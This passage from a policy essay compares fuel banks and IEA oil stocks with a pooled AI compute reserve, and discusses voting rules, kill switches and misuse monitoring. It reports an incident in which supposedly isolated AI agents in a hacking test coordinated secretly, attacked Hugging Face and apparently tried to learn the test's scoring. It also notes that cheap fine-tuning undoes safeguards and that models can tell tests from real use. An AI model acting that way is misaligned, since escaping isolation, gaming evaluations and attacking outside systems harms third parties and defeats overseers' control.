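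The best protection is to place the supply abroad beforehand. The uranium in Kazakhstan is already outside the main supplier states. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that Russia's separate reserve of 120 tonnes is in Siberia, and that ownership would pass to the IAEA only at the port of St Petersburg. If Russia refused to ship the fuel, the agency would have a legal claim but no uranium. It would still have the customer's money, because it pays Russia only after the transfer. The equivalent for AI is to put weights, chips and spare parts in the recipient's country or a friendly third country before any dispute, although the chips' maker may still be able to affect them remotely.

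Even the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan depends on its host country. The agency's treaty with Kazakhstan (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic*, 2016) protects its property from search, seizure and expropriation, including by new legislation, and exempts it from export bans. But the agency must give Kazakhstan a list of what it will export at least 90 days in advance. Local staff run the store, and local authorities guard it and may enter without the agency's consent for inspections, routine work and emergencies. The agency also needed a transit agreement with Russia to move the uranium across Russian territory (World Nuclear News, *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*). Despite the agency's immunity, Kazakhstan could still block a rail shipment by refusing to load the train, and Russia could do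 so by closing the line.

Using several sites limits how much supply any one host can cut off. If a recipient needs 100 units of computing capacity even after losing any one site, it must pay for 200 units with two equal sites, 150 with three and 125 with five. Adding sites therefore reduces the cost of spare capacity, though each site needs its own guards and staff. The IAEA's statute likewise forbids large concentrations of stored nuclear material in one country or region.

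A notice period protects a recipient only if the supplier has to keep serving it until the period ends. The treaty with Kazakhstan runs for ten years from January 2017 and renews automatically for another ten unless either side objects at least a year before the end. Either side can also end it on a year's notice if the other commits a serious breach. If Kazakhstan commits the breach, it must pay to move the bank abroad. An AI treaty could also renew automatically, and could require a host that withdraws to let the others remove their machines first, though it couldn't physically force the host to comply.

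A financial bond gives the supplier state a reason to comply, because the state deposits money that it loses if it breaks its promise. If a government values a cutoff at $8 billion and expects a 50 percent chance of losing the bond, the bond has to exceed $16 billion to deter it. A bond that large might prevent a trade quarrel from leading to a cutoff, but a government that believes a model threatens national security may accept the loss. The forfeited money would then help the recipient pay for a substitute, provided it is in a bank the supplier state can't pressure.

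Arbitration is slower than any of this. In the treaty with Kazakhstan, one side can take six months to name its arbitrator, and the two arbitrators can take another six to choose a third. The president of the International Court of Justice then fills any vacancy, which prevents the kind of deadlock that disabled the WTO's appeals. A reactor that refuels every year or two might be able to wait that long, but a hospital that uses a model every day could not. Arbitrators for AI should therefore be appointed before a dispute begins and have the power to order supply to continue while they consider it. Their rulings will still only work if someone who controls a working data centre is willing to obey them.

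### Why a powerful state might agree

A government whose companies lead in AI has an obvious reason to reject all these limits, since signing nothing leaves it free to cut off supply. Yet the United States accepted limits in Intelsat, which offered it foreign goodwill and ground stations that its technical lead could not provide. MacAskill and Hadshar find that the United States committed to a shared system before consulting its partners and without substantial pressure from them. The first terms also favoured it, partly because long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, counted towards vote shares.

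Under WTO rules, the losing country cannot veto a ruling on its own. A country that expects to complain often gains from this, even though it will sometimes lose. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, and the European Union has filed 114. American support for the system weakened as Washington came to believe that the judges were exceeding their authority. The United States did not need to leave or openly defy a ruling, because it could more easily block the appointment of judges.

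The uranium bank required little of the powerful states. It is a last resort that must not disturb the commercial market, and the United States pledged $49.5 million towards it. The strongest resistance came from some of the countries that such banks were supposed to help. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa were among the eight states that voted against the Russian reserve in 2009, and a diplomat told Horner that the opponents feared for their right to develop nuclear energy themselves. An AI guarantee could meet the same resistance from recipients if they were asked to limit their own programmes.

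The objection is therefore too strong in general, but it is probably right about an unlimited promise covering every future model. Washington is more likely to accept a rule that covers named models, lasts a few years and gives the United States something it can't easily get alone, such as limits on foreign AI development or secure access to chip-making machines. It would also give up less if the guarantee began six months after a model's public release, though free models may have caught up by then.

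## Oil stocks and the design of a pooled compute reserve

A state whose AI supply has stopped needs a substitute quickly, even if the cutoff broke a treaty. Oil importers faced a similar problem when Arab producers cut exports in 1973. The following year they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members hold emergency stocks and have agreed how to share oil in a shortage. States could pool computing capacity in a similar way, but parts of the oil system would not work for chips.

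### How the 1974 treaty shares oil

The IEA's founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, first required each member to hold reserves that could replace its net oil imports for 60 days, and later for 90. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt because they are net exporters, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Every member must also have a plan ready for cutting consumption.

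Sharing begins when the members together lose, or can expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. The members cover any remaining shortfall from their reserves, in proportion to the amount each must hold.

Suppose the group consists of two countries that each consume 100 barrels a day. The importer buys all its oil abroad, while the producer imports 25 barrels and pumps 75. If the importer loses 30 barrels a day, the loss is 15 percent of the group's consumption, so both countries must cut their use to 90. Together they need 180 barrels and have 170. The importer takes 8 of the missing 10 from its reserves and the producer takes 2, because the importer's required reserves are four times as large. The importer now has 70 barrels from abroad and 8 from storage,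 so the producer must send it 12 to reach 90.

A separate rule protects a single country that loses oil supplies equal to more than 7 percent of its consumption. It bears the first 7 percent itself, and the other members make up the rest.

The process starts when IEA staff report that a shortage has reached the trigger. Member governments have up to eight days to review this finding, and the measures take effect within another 15 days unless a large majority votes to stop them. Under the 2018 version of the treaty, which lists 29 members, stopping group-wide sharing requires the votes of at least 22 members who together hold 60 percent of the weighted votes. Stopping help for a single country requires 26 members, so that country can keep receiving help if three others support it. The United States has 45 of the 187 weighted votes but can't stop sharing alone.

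### Sweden's request and the flexible releases

These rules failed to help Sweden in 1979, after the Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies. Sweden had lost more than 7 percent and asked the IEA to activate sharing. According to the official history of the IEA, this was the only formal request in the agency's first two decades. The governing board found too little support for it and asked the staff to study the case further. The staff blamed the shortage on special conditions, including a severe winter and reduced Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, and the shortage eased without the IEA activating the system.

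The favourable voting rule, under which opponents need 26 votes to stop a country's request, applies only after the staff have reported a shortage. Without that report, the country has to win a majority. A compute reserve could avoid this problem by giving a member some temporary capacity as soon as it declares a cutoff.

The formal system was also too rigid for smaller shortages. By the end of 1980 oil had reached about $40 a barrel, although the group's supply loss had never come close to 7 percent. In 1984 the members added a more flexible method, in which they consult and agree what each will do, often by releasing stocks. This can deal with a shortage of any size, but it needs a political decision each time. In 1995 they agreed to consider it before the formal system. The IEA's six collective actions have all used the flexible method, and they put extra oil on the world market without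 directing it to a particular country.

| Date | Cause | Oil that members agreed to supply |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | The same war | 120 million barrels |
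| March 2026 | War with Iran | 400 million barrels |

The 1991 figure, from an IEA factsheet, is a daily rate. It consists mostly of oil from stocks but also counts lower consumption and extra production. About three-quarters of the oil released in 2022 came from public stocks, according to the IEA. The rest came from companies that governments allowed to hold less than usual.

### How much the releases helped

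The effect of these releases is hard to measure because nobody knows what prices would have been without them. IEA (2012) credits the Libyan release with easing a tight market until oil exporters raised production that summer, but the agency was judging its own work. The agency's official history is more cautious about 1980, when members urged oil companies to run down their stocks. It quotes two analysts, Badger and Belgrave, who thought the companies would probably have done so anyway because business was slack and stocks were high.

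The war with Iran was the system's hardest test. It began on 28 February 2026 and largely blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship their oil. When the IEA announced its record release on 11 March, prices rose because traders doubted that it would be enough. The Business Times' *IEA announces record release of strategic stocks in response to Iran war* explains that releasing 100 million barrels in a month would add about 3.3 million barrels a day, against a disruption of around 20 million. Japan said it would start releasing oil without waiting for the agency's formal approval.

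By 13 November the members had released 349 million barrels (Al Bayan, *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*, 2026), and they planned to supply another 71 million by the end of February (Business Standard, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). The IEA estimated that the disruption had removed 2.8 billion barrels from Gulf supplies (Shafaq News, *IEA*, 2026), so the release had replaced about one in eight of the lost barrels.

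World supply overtook demand again in October, mainly because Gulf exports recovered while high prices held down consumption. In The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026), the IEA still calls its faster release of diesel a "critical bridge" until refineries catch up. That is a fair description of what a reserve can do, since the oil stocks gave importers some extra months. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026) put the remaining public stocks at about 1.1 billion barrels in October.

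### Why chips are not barrels

Oil is a misleading model for a compute reserve, although policy analysts, as Leicht notes in *Datacenter Delusions*, often liken compute to twentieth-century oil as a resource that brings its owner wealth and power. Oil can be stored until it is needed, but using it depletes the stock. Chips can't save unused computing time for later, but a thousand of them can do the same work on the hundredth day of a cutoff as on the first, apart from any that have broken.

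Idle chips lose value because newer ones do the same work with less electricity and software makers eventually stop supporting old hardware. An unused data centre also needs much more attention than stored oil, because a pump can fail or a password can expire without staff noticing until an emergency.

Chips are also of little use without a model to run on them. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models but lost no computing capacity of their own. A compute reserve would have helped them only if it had held a suitable model, either an escrowed one or one with openly available weights.

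Dependence on the largest contributor is a further problem. The United States pledged 172 million of the 426 million barrels in the 2026 oil release, or 40 percent (IEA 2026). It had helped start the war, but it was not withholding the oil blocked in the Gulf, so importers could still benefit from its stocks. A compute reserve against an American cutoff would have to manage without American machines. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent.

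### Four ways to hold a reserve

| Design | Cost in normal times | Time to start | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines kept for emergencies | The full price of the chips, plus buildings and staff | Hours | The machines age, or have faults that nobody has noticed |
| Working machines whose users must make way | Regular drills and compensation for users | Hours to a day | The users or the host government refuse |
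| Reciprocal claims on other members' machines | Administration and network connections | A day or more | The host refuses, or loses its own supply too |
| Spare chips in storage | The price of the chips, but little power or staff | Weeks | The chips don't match the servers or software available |

The third design resembles the "tickets" that some countries use to meet their oil obligations. A company abroad keeps the oil and, for a fee, gives the country the right to buy it in an emergency. Under the 1974 treaty, stocks in another country count only if its government has agreed not to block their transfer. States sharing compute would need the same promise from the host government before any crisis.

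A claim on compute is harder to check than an oil ticket. An inspector can measure the oil in a tank, but the machines behind a compute claim are normally busy with other work, and their owner could promise the same capacity to several states. Members would need a public register of claims and regular drills. Delivery is faster, since an answer from a foreign data centre arrives in a fraction of a second, while a tanker can take weeks. But the user has to send data abroad, which the law may forbid for medical or defence records.

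### What idle and displaceable capacity cost

In a hypothetical example, members buy 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) at $40,000 each and replace them after four years. The chips cost $400 million, or $100 million a year before power and buildings, and members pay this even if no cutoff occurs.

Now suppose they use 10,000 chips that researchers already work on, and pay the researchers $3 for each chip-hour they lose. The payments would come to $720,000 a day, or $21.6 million for a 30-day cutoff. One such cutoff every two years would average $10.8 million a year. Drills and standby staff might add $5 million, bringing the total to about $16 million a year. Keeping chips idle would be cheaper only if emergencies lasted more than about 130 days a year.

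Displaceable capacity therefore looks like a much better choice for most of a reserve. Many research jobs can save their progress and resume weeks later. Weather forecasts and other urgent work can't wait, so the members should exclude the machines that run them from the start. The members also need enough machines already running jobs that can be displaced, and the price is low only if somebody has already paid for those machines.

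### How large the reserve should be

A reserve has to meet the peak demand of essential services, which may be a small part of a country's total use of AI. The number of chips is

The number of chips a pooled reserve needs is (peak demand ÷ output of one copy of the model) × chips per copy ÷ share of chips still working at the end of the cutoff.

Suppose hospitals, utilities and other essential users send 4 million requests a day, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens. That averages about 93,000 tokens a second. If demand in the busiest hour is two and a half times the average, the peak is about 231,000 tokens a second. A copy of Kimi K3 on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips might produce 5,000 tokens a second while serving many users at once. The country would need 47 copies, or 1,128 chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has roughly twenty times as many. These figures for demand and speed are invented,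 and a real plan would have to measure both.

Cutting demand helps as much as adding chips. If a small model that needs a tenth of the computation per request can handle half of the requests, the reserve can be 45 percent smaller.

The length of the cutoff matters less for compute than for oil. A six-month oil reserve has to be twice as large as a three-month one. If 10 percent of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the compute reserve needs about 1,160 chips instead of 1,128 for a three-month cutoff, 1,250 for a year and 1,390 for two years. A longer cutoff mainly increases the bill for displaced users and the need for spare parts.

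However, planners should be careful with averages. If nine cutoffs in ten last 20 days and the tenth lasts two years, the average is 91 days. A reserve with spare parts for that long would have far more than it needed in nine cutoffs and far too little in the tenth. Planners would do better to stock enough for the time a country would need to find another permanent supplier.

### Activation step by step

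The oil treaty's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its review and implementation periods can take 23 days in all, while Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. The flexible method is faster, since the IEA says its members can consult within 24 hours if necessary.

1. Declaration. The member reports which service it has lost and how much capacity it needs. It immediately receives a small share of the reserve, perhaps a tenth for 72 hours. A price rise alone doesn't qualify, just as high prices don't trigger an IEA release.

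2. Verification. The reserve's staff have 24 hours to check the claim against measurements from several countries. A member that made a false claim pays for the time it used, plus a penalty.

3. Allocation. The member first cuts its own non-essential use, much as a country under the oil treaty bears the first 7 percent of its loss. The reserve then supplies the rest of what it needs, up to an agreed limit, unless a large majority votes against it within another day.

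4. Model loading. The host sites save their users' work and load a model from a copy they already hold. Reading Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes from local storage at 10 gigabytes a second takes under five minutes. It takes much longer to connect the member's hospitals and ministries and check that their software works with the new model, so they need to practise this beforehand.

5. Priority uses. Each government registers its essential users in advance and ranks them, for example with emergency care, power and water before tax offices. Registration has to stay open during the crisis. When Ukraine limited Starlink to approved terminals in 2026, units that had not registered in time lost their connection.

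6. Repayment. Supply ends once the member's normal service has been stable for an agreed period. The member then pays the market price or returns computing time. A thousand chips used for 30 days add up to 720,000 chip-hours. The members should count the debt in completed work, because an hour on a newer chip is worth more.

### A cutoff that hits every member

Reciprocal claims work well when only one member loses its supply. Suppose five members each need 1,000 chips in an emergency and have each pledged 250. If one member loses its supply, it can draw all 1,000 from the other four. If all five lose their supply together, each has only 250, because the claims move capacity between members without adding any.

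A ban on all foreigners, like the American order of June 2026, would hit every member at once, so the reserve needs machines that its members don't already rely on for essential services. These could be idle machines or research clusters whose work can be interrupted. The members also need to agree on a rationing rule before anyone knows who will need the most compute. Sharing in proportion to contributions would favour rich members, while sharing by population might leave the main contributors unwilling to join. A workable compromise would be to guarantee each member a minimum and share the rest in proportion to contributions.

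### A chip supplier that refuses repairs

The supplier's refusal to send replacements has little effect during a short cutoff, since few chips fail in a month. Over two years, unreplaced failures could disable a fifth of the reserve, and a broken network card or cooling pump can stop a machine whose chips all work. Stored spares are therefore most useful in a long cutoff. Members should buy them with the original machines so that they match, and keep old machines for parts.

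Each country should hold its own spares, because sending American chips from Japan to Germany could count as a reexport, which might require a licence from the government that cut off supply.

The supplier could also stop the reserve from running a protected model, because displaced machines would need fresh attestation to load it during the crisis. An unprotected open-weight model avoids this problem, and custodians who can verify the chips offline would reduce it.

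### Existing and proposed pools

EuroHPC is the largest public example of shared computing in Europe. The European Union and more than 30 European states use it to buy and run supercomputers, including Jupiter. The EU and the host countries divide the computing time roughly according to what they paid, and researchers and companies apply for a share. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" make access easier for small companies and start-ups. The computing time is for research and development, and an award of time does not give a state any claim on the machines if its access to AI is cut off.

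Among these pools, EuroHPC comes closest to offering an emergency right. Its 2021 regulation lets the EU request direct access for emergencies, crisis management and security. But the right belongs to the EU, so a member state that lost its AI supply would have to persuade the EU to use it. The regulation also doesn't set an amount of capacity or a deadline. EuroHPC's machines mostly run scheduled research jobs, so its staff would need to prepare them to answer requests from hospitals around the clock.

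American laboratories, universities and companies did something similar voluntarily in 2020, when they gave researchers supercomputer time to study the coronavirus. Owners can evidently free up capacity in an emergency they all recognise, but they may be less willing if helping a foreign state means defying their own government.

Most proposals for pooling compute, including the one by Abecassis and colleagues, are meant for developing new models. *Programmable Sovereignty* comes closer to proposing a reserve. It argues that states should control a deliberately small amount of pooled computing capacity, enough to make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible.

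Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, published in September 2026, contains the clearest recent proposal. It suggests that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others jointly buy and maintain "strategic inventories of advanced accelerators" and keep open-weight models as a fallback. It says Washington might respond to such a coalition with new licence conditions on chips, and that inventories would be one way to withstand that pressure. Even the strongest of these countries need that protection. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA chips.

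Brookings does not say how large the inventories should be or what would trigger their use. It also calls for a supermajority to approve major allocations, so that no member can dominate or hold out. That is sensible for dividing research time, but in an emergency a member would be in Sweden's position, having to collect votes while its services were down. The coalition could keep the supermajority rule for ordinary allocations but let emergency supply continue unless a supermajority votes to stop it.

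Europe could now add such a right at little cost. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money, and Brookings expects the first to open around mid-2028. The contracts could require operators to hand over part of their capacity within a day of a declared cutoff, at a price fixed in advance. Private investors would charge for this, but probably much less than they would once a crisis had begun.

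## Making cutoff impossible while still stopping misuse

A reserve that keeps running unless a supermajority stops it would also keep running for a member that used it to attack another member's power grid. Any switch that can end a harmful use can also end a lawful one, because whoever holds it can use it for any reason. Removing the switch protects lawful users completely from cutoff, but it also lets a state that breaks the agreement keep everything it has received.

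This matters most when access is the reward for accepting limits. Let A be the value of lasting access, as before, and G what the recipient would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Let c be the chance that it loses access if it cheats, and w the chance that it loses access even though it complies. If a cutoff leaves it with nothing, complying is worth (1 − w)A and cheating is worth (1 − c)A + G. The recipient should therefore comply when

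(c − w)A > G.

If A is 100 and G is 30, cheating has to raise the risk of a cutoff by more than 30 percentage points. Irrevocable access makes both c and w zero, so the recipient risks nothing by cheating. If the supplier cuts off honest and dishonest customers alike, c and w are equal, and the recipient again has no reason to comply. Access encourages compliance only if keeping it depends on the recipient's compliance and not on the supplier's wishes.

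### Conditions that a recipient can meet

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models failed this test. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Only Anthropic could meet that condition, so a ministry in Madrid that had used Fable 5 lawfully could do nothing to get it back.

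Foreign customers also had no chance to answer the accusation. The Wall Street Journal reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and American officials had prompted the order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

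The wording of a condition matters as much as who has to meet it. Suppose a treaty let the supplier suspend a model whenever somebody found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, the supplier would always have a reason to suspend. A narrower rule might require a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that before the order, testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable and found none.

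In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) cites a report that Washington was working with leading companies on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. Kahn adds that Anthropic was working with the government and several large technology companies to develop a shared method for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Such standards would help developers predict what officials will do, but they would not give foreign users any rights.

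A limit on training is a better condition to put on a state's access, since the state decides whether to obey it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitoring those above 10²². It suggests encouraging countries to join by offering benefits that include access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council in charge, so that it could change the rules quickly. But a third country's access would then depend on two governments that might agree to shut out a commercial rival.

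### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing the weights is the clearest case of irrevocable access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can't take them back, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. After release, only the safeguards trained into the model still apply, and a little further training can undo even those.

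Recent evidence suggests that better protection is still a long way off. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that further training on fewer than 100 examples could undo safeguards meant to make open models resist misuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training. Developers also seldom report testing their models against such training before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one frontier open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported tests of this kind.

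These results apply to any recipient that can read and change the weights, including one that gets them from escrow. A hosted model isn't entirely safe either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of one of its closed models for less than 20 cents. However, a company can close a customer's account or withdraw a hosted service, while it can't take back weights that have been downloaded.

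Protection seems to last longer when dangerous material is left out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile training much better than models that developers had patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. A supplier could therefore give a recipient permanent rights to a model that had never learned certain dangerous information, though the model could still use that information if somebody supplied it later. Filtering also looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

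### Openness and restriction

Open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, let researchers check a developer's claims and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model. Open weights also help defenders, who can change a model and run it without anyone's permission. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere. They add that the largest models need so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. But one such group could remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone.

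Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use to places nobody can monitor. He cites a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but not that bans fail to reduce harm overall. His argument is more persuasive about national bans. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, an American government review, conceded in 2024 that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. By July 2026, according to Kahn, the most capable open models all came from Chinese companies.

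The case for restriction rests mainly on what future models may be able to do. In July 2025 *Beyond the Binary* acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. A year later Kahn thought that an open model able to turn software flaws into working attacks was probably only months away. By late October, GLM 5.3 had done so with flaws in Firefox. Testing may not give enough warning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

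Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM 5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then the company widened access through an API, and finally it published the weights. A staged release is a sensible precaution against mistakes because the developer can stop at any point before the final step. But recipients have no guarantee of access until the weights are published, at which point the developer loses control of the model.

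### Six ways to withdraw access

If the weights stay under somebody's control, the parties can choose how to withdraw access.

| Method | Misuse it can stop | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Block one user or one kind of use | A criminal with an account, or requests for working cyberattacks | Labelling a rival's lawful work as dangerous |
| Withdraw access in stages | Growing or repeated misuse that leaves time for warnings | Slowly degrading the service without ever formally cutting it off |
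| Require a quorum of states | Serious breaches that several governments can recognise | Trading votes, or shielding an ally that cheats |
| Require a tribunal's order | Lasting breaches that leave evidence, such as secret training | Delay, by whichever side benefits from it |
| Stop for a fixed time, then restore automatically | An attack in progress, or a fault that engineers can fix within days | Issuing one stop after another |
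| Give several states a kill switch | Dangerous activity at a data centre, even against its host's wishes | A shutdown by any one holder, if one is enough |

The narrowest method that works is usually best, because it leaves other people's access alone. If a police force misuses a model to track journalists, the supplier can block that police force while the country's hospitals keep their service. The supplier needs a way to tell users apart, and in June Anthropic couldn't do this by nationality. A blocked agency might borrow another ministry's account, so the recipient's government would have to share responsibility for its users. A list of approved users can also shut out lawful ones, as happened to Ukrainian units that registered their Starlink terminals late.

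Blocking a kind of use lets the supplier treat every customer alike. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the supplier can refuse such requests everywhere without accusing anyone. The parties should require equal treatment, because otherwise the supplier could use a block to take a profitable ability away from foreign competitors while keeping it at home.

Shared kill switches seem fair because no state has to trust another to act, but they raise the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If nine states can each shut down the service alone, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is almost 17 percent a year. Requiring several holders to act together lowers that risk, but shutdown then depends on another quorum.

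### Nine voters

A quorum can err by failing to stop misuse or by stopping lawful use. Suppose nine states vote, and each backs a justified stop with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3. The middle columns assume that the states vote independently, while the last two assume that the supplier state and two close allies always vote together.

| Votes needed | Justified stop passes | Unjustified stop passes | Justified, with the bloc | Unjustified, with the bloc |
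|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 93.0% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 2.5% | 83.9% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 73.8% | 0.4% | 72.1% | 2.1% |

With independent voters, six votes is the best rule if the two mistakes do equal harm and justified and unjustified motions are equally common. At six votes, the chances of the two mistakes add up to 11.1 percentage points, compared with 11.8 at five and 26.6 at seven. If honest and dishonest recipients face motions equally often, six votes also creates the largest gap between c and w, which gives recipients the strongest reason to comply.

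A missed stop and a wrongful stop will seldom be equally harmful. Five votes becomes the better rule once a missed stop is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a wrongful one, and seven becomes better once a wrongful stop is more than about 8.4 times as bad as a missed one. The best rule also depends on how often motions are justified. If the supplier brings ten unjustified motions for every justified one, seven votes is best even when the harms are equal. The members could therefore require five votes to block one dangerous function for a week and seven to end a country's access.

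A high threshold is more attractive when some states vote as a bloc. If three states vote together, a wrongful stop passes a six-vote threshold three times as often as when everyone votes independently. A wrongful stop then needs to be only about twice as bad as a missed one for seven votes to be the best rule.

No voting threshold can correct an error that all the voters share. If forged evidence convinces all nine members in 5 percent of unjustified motions, at least 5 percent of those motions will pass, even if the vote must be unanimous. The members therefore need their own sources of evidence, and some of them should not be allied with the supplier state.

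### The July 2026 intrusion

An AI system can do a lot of damage while governments confer and vote. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

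A committee could hardly have acted in time. Suppose each of the nine voters has an even chance of answering within an hour, and those who answer vote for a justified stop with probability 0.8. The committee would then get six votes in favour within the hour only about 10 percent of the time. If it needed a full day, a third of a three-day attack would pass before it acted.

In July, however, finding out who was responsible took longer than deciding to act. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI had complete control of the agents throughout and needed nobody's vote, but it didn't know that it had to act. An emergency power is useful only if somebody notices the emergency, and the victim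 may notice first, so a treaty should let victims report an attack directly to whoever can stop it.

The intrusion also shows that the supplier can be the source of the danger. Rules that only let a supplier stop its customers would have been useless to Hugging Face. Under shared control, the other members should have the same emergency powers over the supplier's data centres as the supplier has over theirs.

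### A stop that lapses unless others confirm it

One way to combine speed with shared control is to let the supplier stop a service alone for a short time, perhaps 72 hours. The stop then ends unless six of the nine members confirm it. A deadlock restores the service, so the supplier gains nothing by keeping the others from meeting. But a justified stop also ends if it gets fewer than six votes, which would happen about 9 percent of the time with the independent voters described above.

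A supplier could defeat this rule by issuing stops repeatedly. If it waits one day after each three-day stop before issuing another, the recipient loses the service for three days out of every four. The supplier could easily find a new justification each time. Even rare stops can do serious damage if the supplier chooses when they happen, for example during an election or a military offensive.

The treaty could limit the supplier to two unconfirmed stops a year, totalling at most six days. But if each of nine members could issue two such stops, together they could shut down the service for 54 days a year. The limit should apply to the total time that a recipient loses, whoever issues the stops. It should also cover partial stops, or the supplier could instead slow the service until it is barely usable.

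If the members refuse to confirm a stop, the supplier could have to pay compensation and lose the power to act alone for the rest of the year. It then couldn't respond alone to a real emergency a month later, but any two members from different alliances could be allowed to order a stop together during that time. That would be slower than one state acting alone but much faster than waiting for six votes.

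Automatic restoration has to be built into the hardware as well as written into the treaty. Engineers could design a chip that runs unless it receives a signed stop order, and that resumes when the order expires. Nobody could then cut off the recipient by doing nothing, but the recipient could avoid stop orders by disconnecting the chip from the network. A chip that needs regular licences has the opposite weakness, because it stops if the issuing states fail to act.

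Splitting control of the licence among several states reduces this danger. If a licence needs signatures from any four of nine states, at least six must withhold theirs to stop the chip, the same number as under a rule that requires six votes to stop it. But a state that can't be reached has the same effect as one that refuses, so if three are unreachable, only three others have to refuse. The recipient should therefore hold several weeks of licences in advance, although a recipient that cheats could then keep using the chip for those weeks after the other states stop signing.

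### Seeing misuse without reading everything

These methods work only if someone can see how the recipient uses the model. Companies that run a model for their customers can look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic kept Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days for this purpose, but customers objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Many regulated businesses wanted the company to keep nothing.

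In August OpenAI offered an alternative, a system designed to detect misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without the questions or answers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic announced its own system, developed with more than 100 customers, which keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). On 23 November Bonifacic reported that business customers could now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026).

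Under Anthropic's system, warnings go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This works well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it would be of little use against a state breaking an international agreement, because the warning would go to the government responsible.

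An automatic signal to an outside body would solve that problem, but nearly all of its alarms could be false. Suppose a country sends 4 million requests a day, of which four are part of a serious attack. A filter that catches all four but wrongly flags one lawful request in a thousand would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day, so only roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. Somebody would have to read at least some of the flagged requests before the members could reasonably vote to stop anything.

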